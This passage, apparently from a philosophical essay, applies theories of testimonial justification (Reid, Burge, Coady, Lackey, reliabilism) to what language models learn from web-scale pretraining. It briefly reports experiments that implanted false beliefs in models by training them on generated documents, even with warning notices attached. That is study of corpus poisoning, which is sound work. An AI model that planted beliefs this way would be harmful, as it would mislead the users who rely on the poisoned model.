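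*In defence of gullibility* (Michaelian, 2010) argues that monitoring speakers for signs of dishonesty is no more reliable than trusting them blindly. Michaelian is therefore pessimistic about how much people can know from testimony, but only moderately, because research on how people discover lies outside the laboratory keeps him from concluding that there is no such knowledge. If he is right about monitoring, a model loses little by being unable to hear a writer's tone of voice.

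People are not reliably right about the causes of breast cancer, so by Fricker's standard a model should believe a page about them only if it knows something about the author. It may know a lot about the American Cancer Society, but it will know little about the author of an anonymous post beyond the kind of site that carries it. Some local reductionists are more lenient. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Kenyon answers the objection that a traveller can surely believe a stranger's directions by saying that the context can supply evidence even when the hearer knows very little about the speaker. A model could similarly use what it knows about anonymous posts of that type, which in this case would be a reason for caution.

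Fricker's version is easier for a model to satisfy than Positive Reasons as stated above. She counts a check on a speaker as non-circular if it does not rely on that speaker's testimony. The check can rely on other people's testimony, and she thinks it is misguided to want to justify all testimony without relying on any. A text-only model can therefore have the kind of reasons she asks for. For example, if it finds that a newspaper's crime reports often conflict with court records, it has a reason to trust the newspaper less.

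However, such reasons are only as good as the rest of the corpus. Fricker's hearers start from a common-sense picture of the world, formed partly by testimony and partly by their own experience, and they run into trouble when that picture is badly wrong. A text-only model acquires its picture entirely from documents and can check it only against other documents.

### Checks that do not rest on testimony

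Many current models have access to more than text, and at least four kinds of check can give them evidence beyond testimony.

A model can check arithmetic and proofs. It learned the rules from text, as a child learns them from a teacher, but someone who can follow a proof no longer has to take the result on trust. These checks apply to mathematics and to what follows from given figures. If 42% of the 20 patients in a medical trial are reported to have improved, something is wrong, because 42% of 20 is 8.4. Correct percentages are only weak evidence that the data are real, since someone who made up the data would probably get the percentages right. Similarly, if a chronicle dates a battle to Saturday 14 October 1066, a model can calculate that the date did fall on a Saturday. This is some evidence that the chronicler was careful with dates, but it hardly shows that the battle took place.

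A model can run code to test claims about what programs do, such as a manual's claim that a function sorts a list without altering the original. If the manual's claims prove correct, the model has good grounds for trusting that manual, and perhaps others by the same developers, but almost no further reason to trust works of history. In medicine, a model could rerun a study's analysis on its published data to check whether the conclusion follows, but it would still be taking the researchers' word that the data came from real patients.

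Images and sensor readings cover whatever a camera or an instrument can register. The model could count the arches of the bridge in a photograph, though it would need some assurance that the photograph was unaltered and showed the right bridge. A scan may show a tumour but not what caused it. A photograph of an inscription shows that a mason recorded a king's victory, but concluding that the king won requires trusting the mason.

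Finally, a model can compare predictions with later events. A rain gauge can easily test a forecast of tomorrow's rain, but a model that learns an election result from a newspaper has only compared one document with another. Medical claims are easier to test this way than historical ones, because many of them imply predictions about what will happen to patients, and a model with access to instruments on a hospital ward could test some of these. The antiperspirant claim would be much harder to test, since it implies only a difference in cancer rates among large numbers of women over many years. Historical claims sometimes imply that an excavation will find something, but most concern events that left nothing new to observe.

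These checks support wider trust in testimony about history or medicine only if reliability on one subject is evidence of reliability on others. A standard objection to global reductionism is that testimony is too varied for this. Your friends are probably right about what music they like, for example, but some may be much less reliable about politics. Fricker calls testimony a "rag-bag category" because how likely people are to be right depends on the subject and on how well placed they are to know about it.

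A simple calculation shows how this limits what the checks can establish. Suppose a model considers three hypotheses about the encyclopedia and gives each a probability of one third:

- It is reliable on everything.
- It is reliable only on matters that readers can easily check.
- It is unreliable on everything.

Let "reliable" mean that 95% of the encyclopedia's claims are true and "unreliable" that 50% are. The model checks ten claims about things like arches, and all ten are true. The probability of this is $0.95^{10}$, or about 0.6, whether the encyclopedia is reliable on everything or only on matters that are easy to check. If it is unreliable on everything, the probability is $0.5^{10}$, or about 0.001. The model should now be nearly certain that the encyclopedia is reliable about arches. But its confidence that the encyclopedia is reliable on everything rises only from 33% to just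 under 50%, and a thousand more successes would not take it past 50%.

If people tell the truth partly because they would be ashamed to be caught in a falsehood, as Hume thought, they may be less careful where nobody can catch them. To become more confident in the claims it can't check, a model would need a reason to think that they come from the same process as the claims it can. It would have such a reason if an encyclopedia's editors demanded a good source for every claim, including those the model can't check. Nothing similar connects the people who write programming manuals with the people who write about antiperspirants, so checking the manuals wouldn't give the model this reason to trust claims about antiperspirants.

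### Children and pretraining

Reductionism may be too demanding even for people. Three-year-olds believe what their parents tell them, and seem justified in doing so, but they have not lived long enough to confirm that their parents are usually right. In the eighteenth century, Thomas Reid pointed out that if credulity came from reasoning and experience, it would grow as they did, but it is strongest in childhood. Graham's *Formulating reductionism about testimonial warrant and the challenge from childhood testimony* sets out the reductionist's three demands: the hearer must have reasons of the right kind, the reasons must be justified without testimony, and the hearer must actively use them. Graham argues that very young children meet none of these demands and still have well-founded beliefs. There is growing evidence that children trust some speakers more than others, but he doesn't think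 it rescues reductionism.

Shogenji would disagree, because on his view a child who can understand what people say has already had the experiences that justify trusting them. Fricker replies by making an exception for children at a stage that *Against Gullibility* calls "simple trust", when they believe whatever they understand because they do not yet grasp that an assertion can be false. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Critical notice* (1995), her review of Coady's book, exempts these children from the need for positive reasons that applies to adults. They are justified in believing a speaker as long as they have no reason not to.

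Pretraining resembles this phase in some respects. The model acquires its language and its picture of the world together, from the same text, and at the start it can't assess any of it. But a child is much safer. The people who talk to small children are mostly relatives who wish them well and know the answers to their questions, and the child can often see what they are talking about. A web corpus includes text by advertisers and liars. A pretrained model is also not really a simple truster, because it learns to predict both the wellness blog and the charity's leaflet and can't consistently believe both.

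Exempting everything a model absorbs during pretraining also creates a problem. Slocum and colleagues gave models false beliefs by training them on generated documents, usually with no warning attached. If they had put the same documents in a pretraining corpus, an unconditional exemption would make the resulting beliefs justified, even though the experimenters chose them because they were false. The exemption seems reasonable for children because their teachers are mostly trustworthy, so a developer who wants to claim it for a model should have to show that the corpus is similarly trustworthy.

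Adults still have beliefs they formed in the developmental phase. Fricker does not think they must justify all of these at once, since someone who set aside everything that depends on testimony would have too little left to work with. But she does think people must be able to defend what they claim to know, so they must reconsider particular beliefs when questions arise about them. A chat model can discuss motives and competence, which a simple truster cannot, so it is hard to see why the exemption for simple trusters should still apply to it. It would do well to start by reconsidering beliefs about subjects on which people are often wrong, and beliefs that somebody profits from spreading.

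In practice, it is difficult for a model to get independent evidence that its sources are reliable, because it usually can't tell which documents gave it a belief. It may also be unable to weigh a document's reliability while training on it. In the experiment with warning notices, the models could recognize an untrustworthy document when asked about it, but training on such documents still changed what they believed.

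### Inference to the best explanation

Some reductionists think that hearers can have positive reasons to believe testimony without a long record of checked reports. They rely on inference to the best explanation, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Abduction* (2011) describes as the use of explanatory reasoning to justify hypotheses. Lipton (2007), in *Alien Abduction*, applies it to testimony by proposing that we believe what we are told when its truth is part of the best explanation of our having been told it. Malmgren also defends the view that explanatory inference can supply the reasons reductionists ask for. The textbook *Inferring and Explaining* quotes an earlier version by Gilbert Harman, in which the hearer first infers that the speaker said something because the speaker believes it, and then that the speaker believes it because it is true. Each inference competes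 with other explanations, since the speaker might have something to gain by saying it or might have misremembered.

The leaflet denies a link between antiperspirants and breast cancer, and a good explanation is that the charity's staff read the studies and reported what they found. When a page asserts the link and sells aluminium-free deodorant, the author's wish for customers explains the claim at least as well as its truth would. A model can reason this way about a page whose author it has never come across. But it judges which explanation is best by using beliefs about charities, studies and deodorant sellers, and a text-only model got all of those from testimony. Inference to the best explanation therefore helps it meet Fricker's standard but not the stricter Positive Reasons.

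A model might do better by applying the method to its corpus as a whole. It has direct access to the words in its documents, as a hearer does to the sound of a voice. Very large numbers of people who never met have written about the same coastlines, kings and boiling points, and their accounts mostly fit together, which would be hard to explain if most of them were making things up. Like Shogenji's argument about the train, this inference starts from the fact that people made these statements, without assuming they were right. It therefore seems to satisfy even the strict requirement that the reasons not rest on testimony.

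However, this conclusion gives a model only some reason to trust its corpus on matters that many people were in a position to know and few had a motive to lie about. It offers little support for disputed claims, because false claims can also be consistent with one another. People who write that antiperspirants cause breast cancer tend to describe the same trapped toxins, and retelling explains this agreement as well as the truth of the story would.

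It is also unclear whether the model has to make the inference itself. Pretraining adjusts the weights to predict text, and no step compares explanations. Shogenji asks only that a hearer's evidence support the belief by standard rules of inference, even if the hearer could not make the inference, and a model might meet this condition. Fricker requires the hearer to be able to defend the belief. A chat model could easily defend trusting the charity over the deodorant seller, but the model that cited a nonexistent Dr Marconi also offered a defence. A defence should therefore count only if it reflects what the belief depends on.

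## Default trust and the reasons that defeat it

Non-reductionists hold that a hearer may believe what a speaker says, even without being able to defend the belief, unless an undefeated defeater indicates that the testimony is false or unlikely to be true. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls this thesis Presumptive Right. Smith (2023), in *Doxastic Justification and Testimonial Beliefs*, describes it as a default in which the speaker's word gives the hearer some justification that other evidence can strengthen or outweigh.

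A corpus tests the thesis because the same sentence can occur in it for very different reasons. Suppose "Antiperspirants cause breast cancer" occurs in five documents. A character says it in a novel, a satirical site runs it as a headline, a company that sells aluminium-free deodorant prints it in an advertisement, a cancer charity quotes it to deny it, and a language model writes it in an article that nobody checks. In a sixth document, an encyclopedia entry, the editors have replaced the sentence with a statement that studies have found no clear link.

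Presumptive Right covers only what speakers assert, so it doesn't give a reader the right to believe the sentence merely because a novelist's character said it or a charity quoted it. Whether it covers the other documents depends on the reason for accepting Presumptive Right.

### Reid's two dispositions

Thomas Reid gave the classic argument in 1764, in passages that Diller (2010), in *Refining Reid’s Principle of Credulity*, reproduces. Combined with the comparison Reid draws between testimony and perception, it runs roughly as follows:

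1. People have a natural propensity to speak the truth. Nobody lies without some temptation.
2. People have a matching disposition to believe what others tell them. It has no limit in children until they meet with deceit, and it remains strong in adults.
3. Because the two dispositions match, people who believe what they hear will mostly believe truths.
4. People may rely on their natural faculties, such as sight, unless they have a reason not to.
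5. So people may believe what others tell them unless they have a reason not to.

Reid thought that even the greatest liars "speak truth a hundred times" for each lie. But the propensity he describes is to say what one believes, and sincere people can be wrong. A blogger who sincerely fears antiperspirants follows this propensity as much as a cancer specialist does. A deodorant company has the kind of temptation to lie that Reid thought could overcome it.

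Herbert (2025), in *Testimonial monitoring and the redundancy challenge*, gives a modern explanation of why most people tell the truth. Liars risk resentment, a bad reputation and shame. An anonymous poster avoids much of the first two, though perhaps not the shame. Reid's argument applies best to the encyclopedia entry, because its editors had little to gain by lying and could correct one another's honest mistakes. It applies least well to the machine-generated article. The model's developers may have trained it to be truthful, but that would be a fact about one model, and we can't presume it from human nature.

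The match between the disposition to tell the truth and the disposition to trust what others say is harder to find in a language model. Reid believed that God gave people both dispositions so that they could learn from one another. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Alvin Plantinga similarly holds that testimony supports belief only because people are designed to trust others in an environment where speakers generally tell the truth. A model's readiness to absorb text comes from its developers, who could run the same training program on medical journals or on conspiracy sites. Any match between that readiness and the truthfulness of the text therefore results from the developers' choices.

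### Burge's Acceptance Principle

Tyler Burge's 1993 argument does not depend on human nature. Under his Acceptance Principle, a person is entitled to accept anything intelligible that someone presents as true, unless there are stronger reasons not to. As Herbert explains, an entitlement in Burge's sense is a right that its holder need not understand or have access to. The principle could therefore cover a model that can't explain where its beliefs came from.

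Graham (2016), in *Sincerity and the Reliability of Testimony*, sets out the argument for it:

1. An intelligible assertion is a sign of a rational source, because producing one takes a being that forms beliefs and intentions for reasons.
2. A rational source is a sign of truth, because a rational being has mostly true beliefs and does not make assertions about matters on which it is incompetent.
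3. So an intelligible assertion is a sign of truth, and a hearer may accept it unless there is a stronger reason not to.

One objection is that rational people sometimes have good reasons to lie. Burge replies that reason has the function of presenting truth, whatever the speaker's interests. A liar may be rational in one way while going against this function, so hearers may presume that a speaker is sincere unless they have a special reason to doubt it.

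Graham accepts the Acceptance Principle but doubts that Burge has derived it from the nature of reason. Something can have a function without performing it reliably. For example, a rabbit's alarm system has the function of detecting danger, but most of its alarms may be false. Similarly, reason could have the function of presenting truth even if rational speakers did not usually present it. Also, much of what people report comes from perception, and Burge later gave up the view that perception must be reliable.

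Burge's argument deals well with some of the six documents. Nobody presents the sentence as true in the novel or the charity's leaflet, and the advertiser's interest in selling deodorant is a special reason for suspicion. Satire is harder to deal with because, in Graham's version of the principle, hearers may accept an assertion as they understood it, even if they misunderstood it. A reader who had no sign that a page was satirical could therefore be entitled to a false belief, and so perhaps could a model. The machine-generated article's status depends on whether its source is rational. Burge does not limit his argument to human speakers, so the article may qualify if the model that wrote it forms beliefs for reasons. If that model only imitated health articles, its fluency is evidence that rational people wrote the articles it imitated.

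The entitlement also depends on where the hearer learned to understand language. Graham explains that, for Burge, a way of forming beliefs must work properly and be reliable in normal conditions, roughly those in which the ability formed. For people, these include the circumstances in which they learned to talk. An adult who later ends up among habitual liars keeps the entitlement until there is a reason to suspect them.

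A text-only model learned to understand language from its corpus, so the corpus seems to be its normal conditions. If most assertions in the corpus are true, the model might be entitled to accept what it reads there, including the occasional lie. But if a developer had trained it on false documents from the start, its abilities would not have formed in a better environment that could justify its trust. Graham counts a process as reliable only if it succeeds more often than not. A model that accepted each of the sampled Dolma pages on antiperspirants would be right 57% of the time, assuming there is no link. That meets Graham's standard but is a poor basis for trust. Burge's theory also concerns abilities whose function is to produce true beliefs, but pretraining rewards a network for predicting text.

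### Coady's argument from understanding

C. A. J. Coady argues that nobody could learn a language from speakers who were mostly wrong. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy presents the argument through an encounter with Martians whose language nobody on Earth knows:

1. A visitor can work out what the Martians' words mean only by noticing what is happening when they use them.
2. To do this, the visitor has to assume that what the Martians say generally fits what is happening.
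3. So a visitor who can interpret the Martians' testimony must take it to be generally reliable.

If Martians used a certain word whenever the sun was out, a visitor would conclude that it meant sunshine, not that it meant rain and the Martians were always wrong about the weather.

As a counterexample, Peter Graham imagines honest people who understand one another perfectly but whose faulty senses or memories give them mostly false beliefs about everything beyond their immediate surroundings. They could teach a visitor their words for nearby objects, but the visitor would still be wise to doubt what they said about anything farther away.

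The argument fails at an earlier step for a text-only model, which learns words only from other words. A novel or an advertisement would teach it English grammar about as well as an encyclopedia would. Its fluency is therefore evidence that its corpus had regular patterns. False text can have such patterns too, as the consistent errors in Krestnikov's experiment did.

A defender of Coady could point out that the people who wrote the corpus learned to speak in the ordinary way. If Coady is right about them, most of what they say about rain, chairs and breakfast must be true, and a model could benefit by learning from what they wrote. But people do not learn the word "cancer" by observing what causes it. Everyone who writes about antiperspirants could use the words correctly and still be wrong about whether antiperspirants cause cancer, just as Graham's imagined people are wrong about the next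 valley.

### Whether a model is a hearer

Reid, Burge and Coady all have in mind someone listening to a speaker, but hardly anyone who wrote the text in a corpus was addressing a model. This difference matters a great deal on the assurance view, whose defenders include Richard Moran and Edward Hinchman. They hold that a speaker who tells you something takes responsibility for its truth and invites you to trust them, which leaves you less to establish for yourself. A blogger may invite human readers to trust the blog, but that invitation doesn't extend to a model trained on it.

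People also learn from words meant for others. Smith asks whether it matters that a customer in a coffee shop only overhears one student tell another that the Jaguars came back to beat the Titans. The customer seems to have no less reason to believe it than the student's friend does. Similarly, a historian might find a merchant's letters to his brother about the price of wool. The merchant gave the historian no assurance, so on the assurance view the historian can only use the letters as evidence. A model would have to treat its whole corpus the same way, and would again face the reductionist's problem of showing that the evidence is good.

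Jennifer Lackey's definition of testimony does not require an audience in this way. Freiman (2024) reports the definition in *AI-Testimony, Conversational AIs, and Our Anthropocentric Theory of Testimony*: someone testifies by an act of communication if they reasonably intend it to convey some information, or if others can reasonably take it to convey that information. On this definition, the merchant's letters, the advertisement and the encyclopedia entry all count as testimony, whoever reads them. The novel does not count as testimony about cancer, because no reasonable reader would take it that way.

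Lackey's definition has trouble with the machine-generated article because she holds that only persons can testify. Freiman finds that most philosophers agree, on the grounds that machines have no intentions, bear no responsibility for their output and cannot betray trust. He proposes a separate category of AI-testimony for statements that an AI produces without direct human involvement and that seem to the recipient like a person's. Elizabeth Fricker calls recorded station announcements "fake testimony", but accepts that a traveller who learns the voice is automated has no less reason to believe it. So if the article isn't testimony, a right to trust testimony gives no reason to believe it, but other reasons still might.

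Even if most of a corpus is testimony, the model has to understand it as someone's claim and then accept it. A historian reading a merchant's letter understands that the merchant is claiming the price of wool has gone up, and then believes or doubts the claim. Graham similarly separates understanding that someone has asserted a thing from accepting it. Non-reductionists think people often believe what they hear without reasoning about it, so a model would not be disqualified merely because it never deliberated. But pretraining changes the weights without any step at which the model represents a page as a claim and then accepts it.

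A trained model reading a page in its prompt is much more like the historian. It can report the page's claims without believing them, and it can compare them with other pages. Presumptive Right applies more naturally to that model than to the same network during pretraining, and the difference also affects how each can respond to reasons for doubt.

### The blogger and the aliens' notebook

Critics who say that Presumptive Right permits gullibility rely on Fricker's example of an anonymous blogger and Lackey's example of an alien who drops a notebook. In both cases the reader has no reason to doubt the writer and no positive reason to trust them. If believing either writer would be irrational, then having no reason for doubt can't be enough to justify belief.

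Non-reductionists can answer the two cases differently. An adult who uses the web knows that anonymous authors are often wrong about health, which is already a reason to doubt the blogger on that subject. Presumptive Right would then imply, as Fricker holds, that the reader should not simply believe the post. This reply is less useful for a reader who has never used the web, whose belief might well be justified until they learn what the web is like.

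The notebook is harder because the reader knows nothing about alien writers. Some non-reductionists say that the reader may believe it anyway. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, they can add that refusing to believe people without any reason to doubt them is also a fault. Critics can reply with an argument that Laurence BonJour developed about clairvoyance. Most philosophers agree that someone with a reliable power of clairvoyance should not trust it if they have strong evidence that it is unreliable. BonJour thinks they also should not trust it if they have no evidence either way, and that anyone who accepts the first claim should accept the second. Applied to a stranger's word, the argument implies that there is no default right to trust it.

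Christopher Green answers by citing the law of fraud. Courts hold that fraud victims were not justified in relying on a false statement if they had reasons to doubt it, but do not require them to have had evidence that the speaker was reliable. This shows that courts can apply the distinction. It is weaker evidence about what makes a belief reasonable, because courts also have to decide who should bear a loss and may not want to favour the person who committed the fraud.

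A model early in pretraining is less able to judge what it reads than the person who finds the notebook. That person knows English and understands irony, and can at least wonder whether the aliens understand irony too. The model has not yet learned that some text is satire or advertising. By the end of pretraining it has learned this, so when it reads an anonymous health page, it has the same reasons for doubt as an experienced web user. But it cannot reread the pages it was trained on before it learned this.

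### Reasons against the claim and against the source

Philosophers often distinguish rebutting defeaters, which count against a claim, from undercutting defeaters, which count against its source. The study of 800 women is a rebutting defeater, so a reader who trusts it should lean towards thinking that there is no link. Discovering that a blogger sells deodorant is an undercutting defeater, which removes whatever support the blog gave but is not evidence that antiperspirants are safe.

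They also affect different parts of a corpus. Evidence against the link applies to every page that asserts it, including those written honestly. Evidence that the blogger is dishonest applies to whatever else the blogger wrote, perhaps about fluoride, but it gives no reason to doubt other people's pages on antiperspirants unless those pages were copied from the blog. To use evidence of dishonesty properly, a model would need to retain some connection between a claim and the people who made it.

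Defeaters also differ in how they relate to what the hearer believes. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists three kinds:

- Doxastic defeaters are beliefs that the hearer already has, such as a belief that the blogger sells deodorant.
- Normative defeaters are beliefs that the hearer would have after doing what a responsible believer should.
- Factual defeaters remove justification simply by being true. A reader might happen upon the one honest leaflet among hundreds of convincing fakes, for example, though some philosophers doubt that this removes justification.

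A model can have doxastic defeaters if it has beliefs. Normative defeaters depend on what the model could have checked. A model in pretraining can't look up who owns a website, so it is hard to blame it for not knowing. A chat model with web search can look this up, so if someone asks it about a suspicious page, its failure to check might count against what it believes. Factual defeaters don't depend on anything the model does. If its corpus contains hundreds of fake leaflets, they might undermine its belief in the genuine one even though it never learned that they were fakes.

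Presumptive Right supports neither answer about antiperspirants until there is a reason to favor some pages over others. It matters more for claims that nobody disputes. Suppose a single local website says that a town's bridge opened in 1874. A strict reductionist would want independent evidence that the site is reliable, but a non-reductionist can let the model believe the claim without it. Much of what a model learns about obscure people and places probably rests on a single undisputed source like this.

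### Alertness during training

A hearer could avoid defeaters by never noticing them. Sanford Goldberg imagines Polyanna, who believes everyone. As Herbert retells the case, Erika tells Polyanna something that Polyanna has no reason to doubt. But Polyanna would have believed Erika even with excellent reasons for doubt, so Goldberg concludes that her belief is unjustified. He and David Henderson therefore add to non-reductionism the condition that hearers must be alert to defeaters, meaning that they would have noticed and responded to any that were present.

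Goldberg thinks hearers can effortlessly meet the requirement to watch for signs of untrustworthiness. They unconsciously and continually compare what they hear with what they already believe, and a conflict prompts them to stop and think. Fricker also requires hearers to watch for these signs, but objects that a view with this requirement is no longer really non-reductionist. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, this part of the disagreement is probably mainly about the label "non-reductionist".

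Herbert questions whether alertness is necessary if the aim is to have mostly true beliefs. Someone who picks blindfolded from a jar of 90 red marbles and 10 blue ones will usually get a red one. Herbert argues that believing people without checking is similarly reliable if nearly everyone is honest. This argument does not carry over to disputed subjects in a web corpus, where the mix can be closer to 57 and 43 than to 90 and 10, and honest authors can be wrong.

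Pretraining has no obvious counterpart to stopping to think. When the network reads a document, it gives each possible next token a score, and then converts the scores into probabilities. Let $s$ be the score of the token that actually comes next and $p$ the probability the network gave it. The loss on that token is $-\ln p$, and training pushes the score up in proportion to

$$-\frac{\partial(-\ln p)}{\partial s} = 1 - p.$$

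The training push towards a token is one minus the probability the network gave it, so a token given 0.95 gets a push of 0.05 and a token given 0.02 gets a push of 0.98. The changes to individual weights depend on further details, but a document tends to produce a stronger push towards its own content when it conflicts with what the network has learned. An alert hearer, by contrast, becomes more reluctant to believe a report that conflicts with everything else they have learned.

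What the network learns from this push still depends on the surrounding text. If the earlier part of a page is plainly satirical, the network can learn that satirical sites print such headlines, with little effect on its factual answers. This would be a form of alertness if it worked reliably. But in the experiment by Slocum and colleagues, warning notices had little effect on the models' belief in plausible falsehoods. Those models had trained on tens of thousands of documents that agreed with one another, though, so the result may not hold for a single falsehood that carries a warning in an ordinary corpus.

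Perhaps someone other than the learner could provide the alertness, as Goldberg suggests parents do for young children by shielding them from false reports the children could not detect. He accepts the surprising consequence that a child's knowledge depends partly on what goes on in other people's minds. Developers who filter a corpus could protect a model in the same way, but only if they filter for accuracy. A quality classifier may let through a well-written article that makes false claims about the dangers of antiperspirants.

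After training, a model can also search for better evidence before it answers a question. The search could give it justification for its final answer, but it would not show that the belief it acquired in training was justified at the time.

### Background beliefs and existing weights

Smith argues that even an alert hearer never relies on a speaker's word alone. In one example, you ask a friend who knows baseball how a player is doing, and she says he is batting .350. This surprises you because he batted only .130 last season, but you know that players have good years and that your friend is usually right, so you believe her. If she had said he had a perfect average, you would have wondered whether she was joking or whether he had only just started playing. In both cases, you use what you already know about baseball, your friend and conversation to interpret and judge her answer.

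Smith makes two claims about beliefs from testimony. The weaker is that people always base these beliefs partly on background information, in the sense that the information helps to cause them. The stronger is that people always infer them from the speaker's word together with that information. Both claims go further than Goldberg and Henderson's condition because they require background information to contribute every time, whereas a hearer can meet the condition by being ready to react to signs of trouble, even if none appear.

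Smith concludes only that a speaker's word is never sufficient for a justified belief, because the hearer must also form the belief properly from that word and the background. If a friend who is selling you a table says there is nothing wrong with it, and you believe him out of affection, you are not justified, even if he is trustworthy. Non-reductionists could add this requirement to their theory, and Smith does not say that hearers need further reasons of their own. Someone who follows Burge might object that forming the belief properly merely allows testimony to justify it, much as hearing the words does. Smith replies that the way someone forms a belief is part of what makes it justified.

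A model's existing weights fit the weaker claim well. They determine what the network predicts as it reads a document, and therefore how training on the document changes it. The same page on antiperspirants would affect a network with random weights differently from one that had learned about sweat glands and clinical trials. The stronger claim is more doubtful because it depends on what counts as inference. Some philosophers count any process that extracts new information from old, which might include a training step, but others require the thinker to be conscious of making the inference.

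At the start of pretraining, however, the weights contain no information about the world, so the model has no background when it trains on the first documents. What it learns from them becomes part of the background for later ones. Smith warns that parts of a person's background may have too much influence because they come to mind easily, and repetition could have a similar effect on a model. When developers include the highest-scoring pages seven times, they give those pages more influence over how the model learns from the rest.

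The background does seem to offer some resistance, since implausible claims were harder to implant than plausible ones. But forming beliefs in a right way takes more than resisting wild claims. Smith does not define the right way, though he mentions Ernest Sosa's view that it could mean exercising a competence, which is a disposition to form beliefs that fit one's evidence. A training process shows little of that competence if it implants a plausible falsehood about as deeply with a warning as without one. The same process would show no more competence if the documents happened to be true.

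## Justification from reliable sources and reliable learning

Process reliabilists hold that a belief is justified if the process that produced it tends to produce true beliefs, whether or not the believer can defend it. This makes the view attractive for language models, which usually can't tell which pages a belief came from.

Goldman set out the theory in *What Is Justified Belief?* (1979), which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reliabilist Epistemology* treats as a turning point in the study of justification. Wishful thinking, guesswork and hasty generalization often lead to false beliefs, while perception, memory and good reasoning mostly lead to true ones. Goldman thinks this explains why we call a lucky guess unjustified. Justification also comes in degrees. Someone who sees a mountain goat from 30 yards away is better justified in believing it is there than someone who glimpses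 it in the distance. Goldman doesn't specify exactly how reliable a process must be to justify a belief, but it need not be perfect, so a justified belief can be false.

Reasoning and memory need a different standard, because even good reasoning leads to falsehoods if it starts from false premises. Goldman requires them to be only conditionally reliable, meaning that they mostly produce true beliefs when they start from true ones, but the starting beliefs must also be justified. The stricter standard seems to apply to pretraining, because the pages in a corpus are not beliefs that the model already holds. Training must therefore produce mostly true beliefs from the text that the model actually gets. Conditional reliability might be easy to achieve, since a model that learned from an entirely accurate corpus would presumably acquire mostly true beliefs.

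On Goldman's theory, a belief can stay justified after the believer has forgotten the evidence for it. But suppose Jones has accurate memories of being seven, and his parents, whom he has every reason to trust, falsely tell him that he had amnesia at that age and that these memories are not genuine. If he ignores them, his beliefs still come from a reliable memory, but they don't seem justified. Goldman therefore also requires that the believer have no other reliable process available that would have led them to give up the belief. By this he means thinking through evidence they already have, not looking for more. A chat model that has learned about the antiperspirant studies, but repeats the rumour when a question assumes it, would probably fail this condition.

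Goldman also counts only events inside the believer as part of the process. If two models go through the same training program, one on reference works and the other on propaganda, they have therefore used the same process, and its reliability depends on the range of text over which we measure it. Goldman imagines a demon who makes wishful thinking reliable by making people's wishes come true, and in response he considers measuring reliability only in environments that nobody has deliberately arranged. Under this restriction, a false belief that experimenters implant with generated documents would not count against the process, because the experimenters arranged the environment. Strangely, the implanted belief could then be justified if training on ordinary text is reliable.

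### Reliable speakers and modest reasons

One way to avoid this result is to count how the text was produced as part of the process. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a case that Sanford Goldberg uses to argue for this. Wilma knows that Fred is reliable, and he tells her that Barney has been at a conference all day. In one version, Fred knows this. In another, he makes it up and happens to be right. Wilma's thinking is the same in both, but she seems to know where Barney was only if Fred did.

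Jennifer Lackey's hybrid view requires the speaker's statement to be reliable and the hearer to have some positive reasons for accepting it that do not rest on testimony. These reasons can be weaker than the ones reductionists ask for, because they need only make it not irrational to rely on the speaker, rather than justify the belief by themselves.

Faulkner's review of Lackey's *Learning from Words* (2009) discusses her argument that good reasons for trusting a speaker are not enough to justify believing what the speaker says. In one example, Helen, whom her friend rightly trusts, tells him that Pauline is reliable about birds. He therefore reasonably believes what Pauline says about the albatross, but Pauline knows little about birds and is an unreliable source on them.

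A text-only model could probably meet Lackey's demand on hearers for some subjects. Millions of strangers' accounts of coastlines and boiling points fit together, which gives the model a modest reason to trust them without assuming that any of them is right. Whether the model is justified then depends largely on its sources. An encyclopedia whose editors check every entry would meet Lackey's demand on speakers, and a deodorant seller's blog would not, even if the model could not tell them apart.

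Lackey judges testimony by the reliability of the statement rather than the speaker's belief in it. In her example, a creationist teacher accurately teaches evolution from textbooks without believing it, and the pupils still learn from her. On much of the web, people pass on tables and reports they have not assessed. On Lackey's view, these pages can be good sources if the copying is accurate and the originals were reliable.

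One objection that matters for models concerns sources that a believer can't tell apart. Suppose Rebecca, who is reliable, tells you that traffic is bad on one road, and Umar, who isn't, tells you that another road is clear. You have no reason to trust one more than the other, yet any view that counts the speaker's reliability seems to imply that you are justified in believing only Rebecca. A model is in this position with a great many pages in its corpus. A reliabilist can accept that a believer may be unable to tell which of its beliefs are justified, but this makes justification less useful as a guide to what the model should believe.

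Faulkner objects that Lackey's view is a sophisticated form of reductionism. If a hearer has reasons to treat a statement as a sign of the truth, and it is a reliable one, the hearer learns from it much as they would from a thermometer. This may be a fair criticism of her account of conversation, but it seems less damaging when the account is applied to a model, since hardly anyone who wrote the model's corpus was addressing it.

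### Which process to assess

Reliabilists also have to say which type of process they are assessing. In *The Generality Problem for Reliabilism*, Conee and Feldman (1998) describe a woman called Smith who looks through a window and sees a maple tree. The events that cause her belief happen only once, so it makes no sense to ask how often they lead to the truth. We can ask this only about a type of process, and the process that produced her belief belongs to many types, including vision, judging a tree by the shape of its leaves, and identifying a tree behind a solid obstruction (here, the window). Some of these types are much more reliable than others.

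The same difficulty arises for a model. Suppose it learns from an online chemistry textbook that table salt melts at 801°C, and from a wellness blog that antiperspirants cause breast cancer. With invented success rates, the results might look like this:

| Description of the process | Belief about salt | Belief about antiperspirants |
|---|---|---|
| Learning from the web | 80% reliable | 80% reliable |
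| Learning a subject from one kind of source | 97% (chemistry from textbooks) | 50% (health from wellness blogs) |
| Learning this claim from this page | 100% | 0% |

The two beliefs are equally justified under the broadest description. Under the narrowest, every true belief is justified and every false one is unjustified, so justification is the same as truth. The middle description gives a sensible answer, but we can't choose it merely because we like the answer. Conee and Feldman say that a solution must select types on principle, give plausible verdicts, and not bring in a separate judgement about how good the evidence is. They conclude that the prospects for a solution are "worse than bleak" after examining types drawn from common sense, from science and from the context of the discussion.

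In *Algorithm and Parameters*, Lyons proposes that the relevant type of process is the complete procedure that turns inputs into outputs, plus the values of all psychological variables that affect it. In pretraining, the same procedure runs on every page. Learning from the textbook and learning from the blog would therefore be different types of process only if something in the network's state caused it to learn from them in different ways. This seems possible late in training, when the network can distinguish them, but not at the start.

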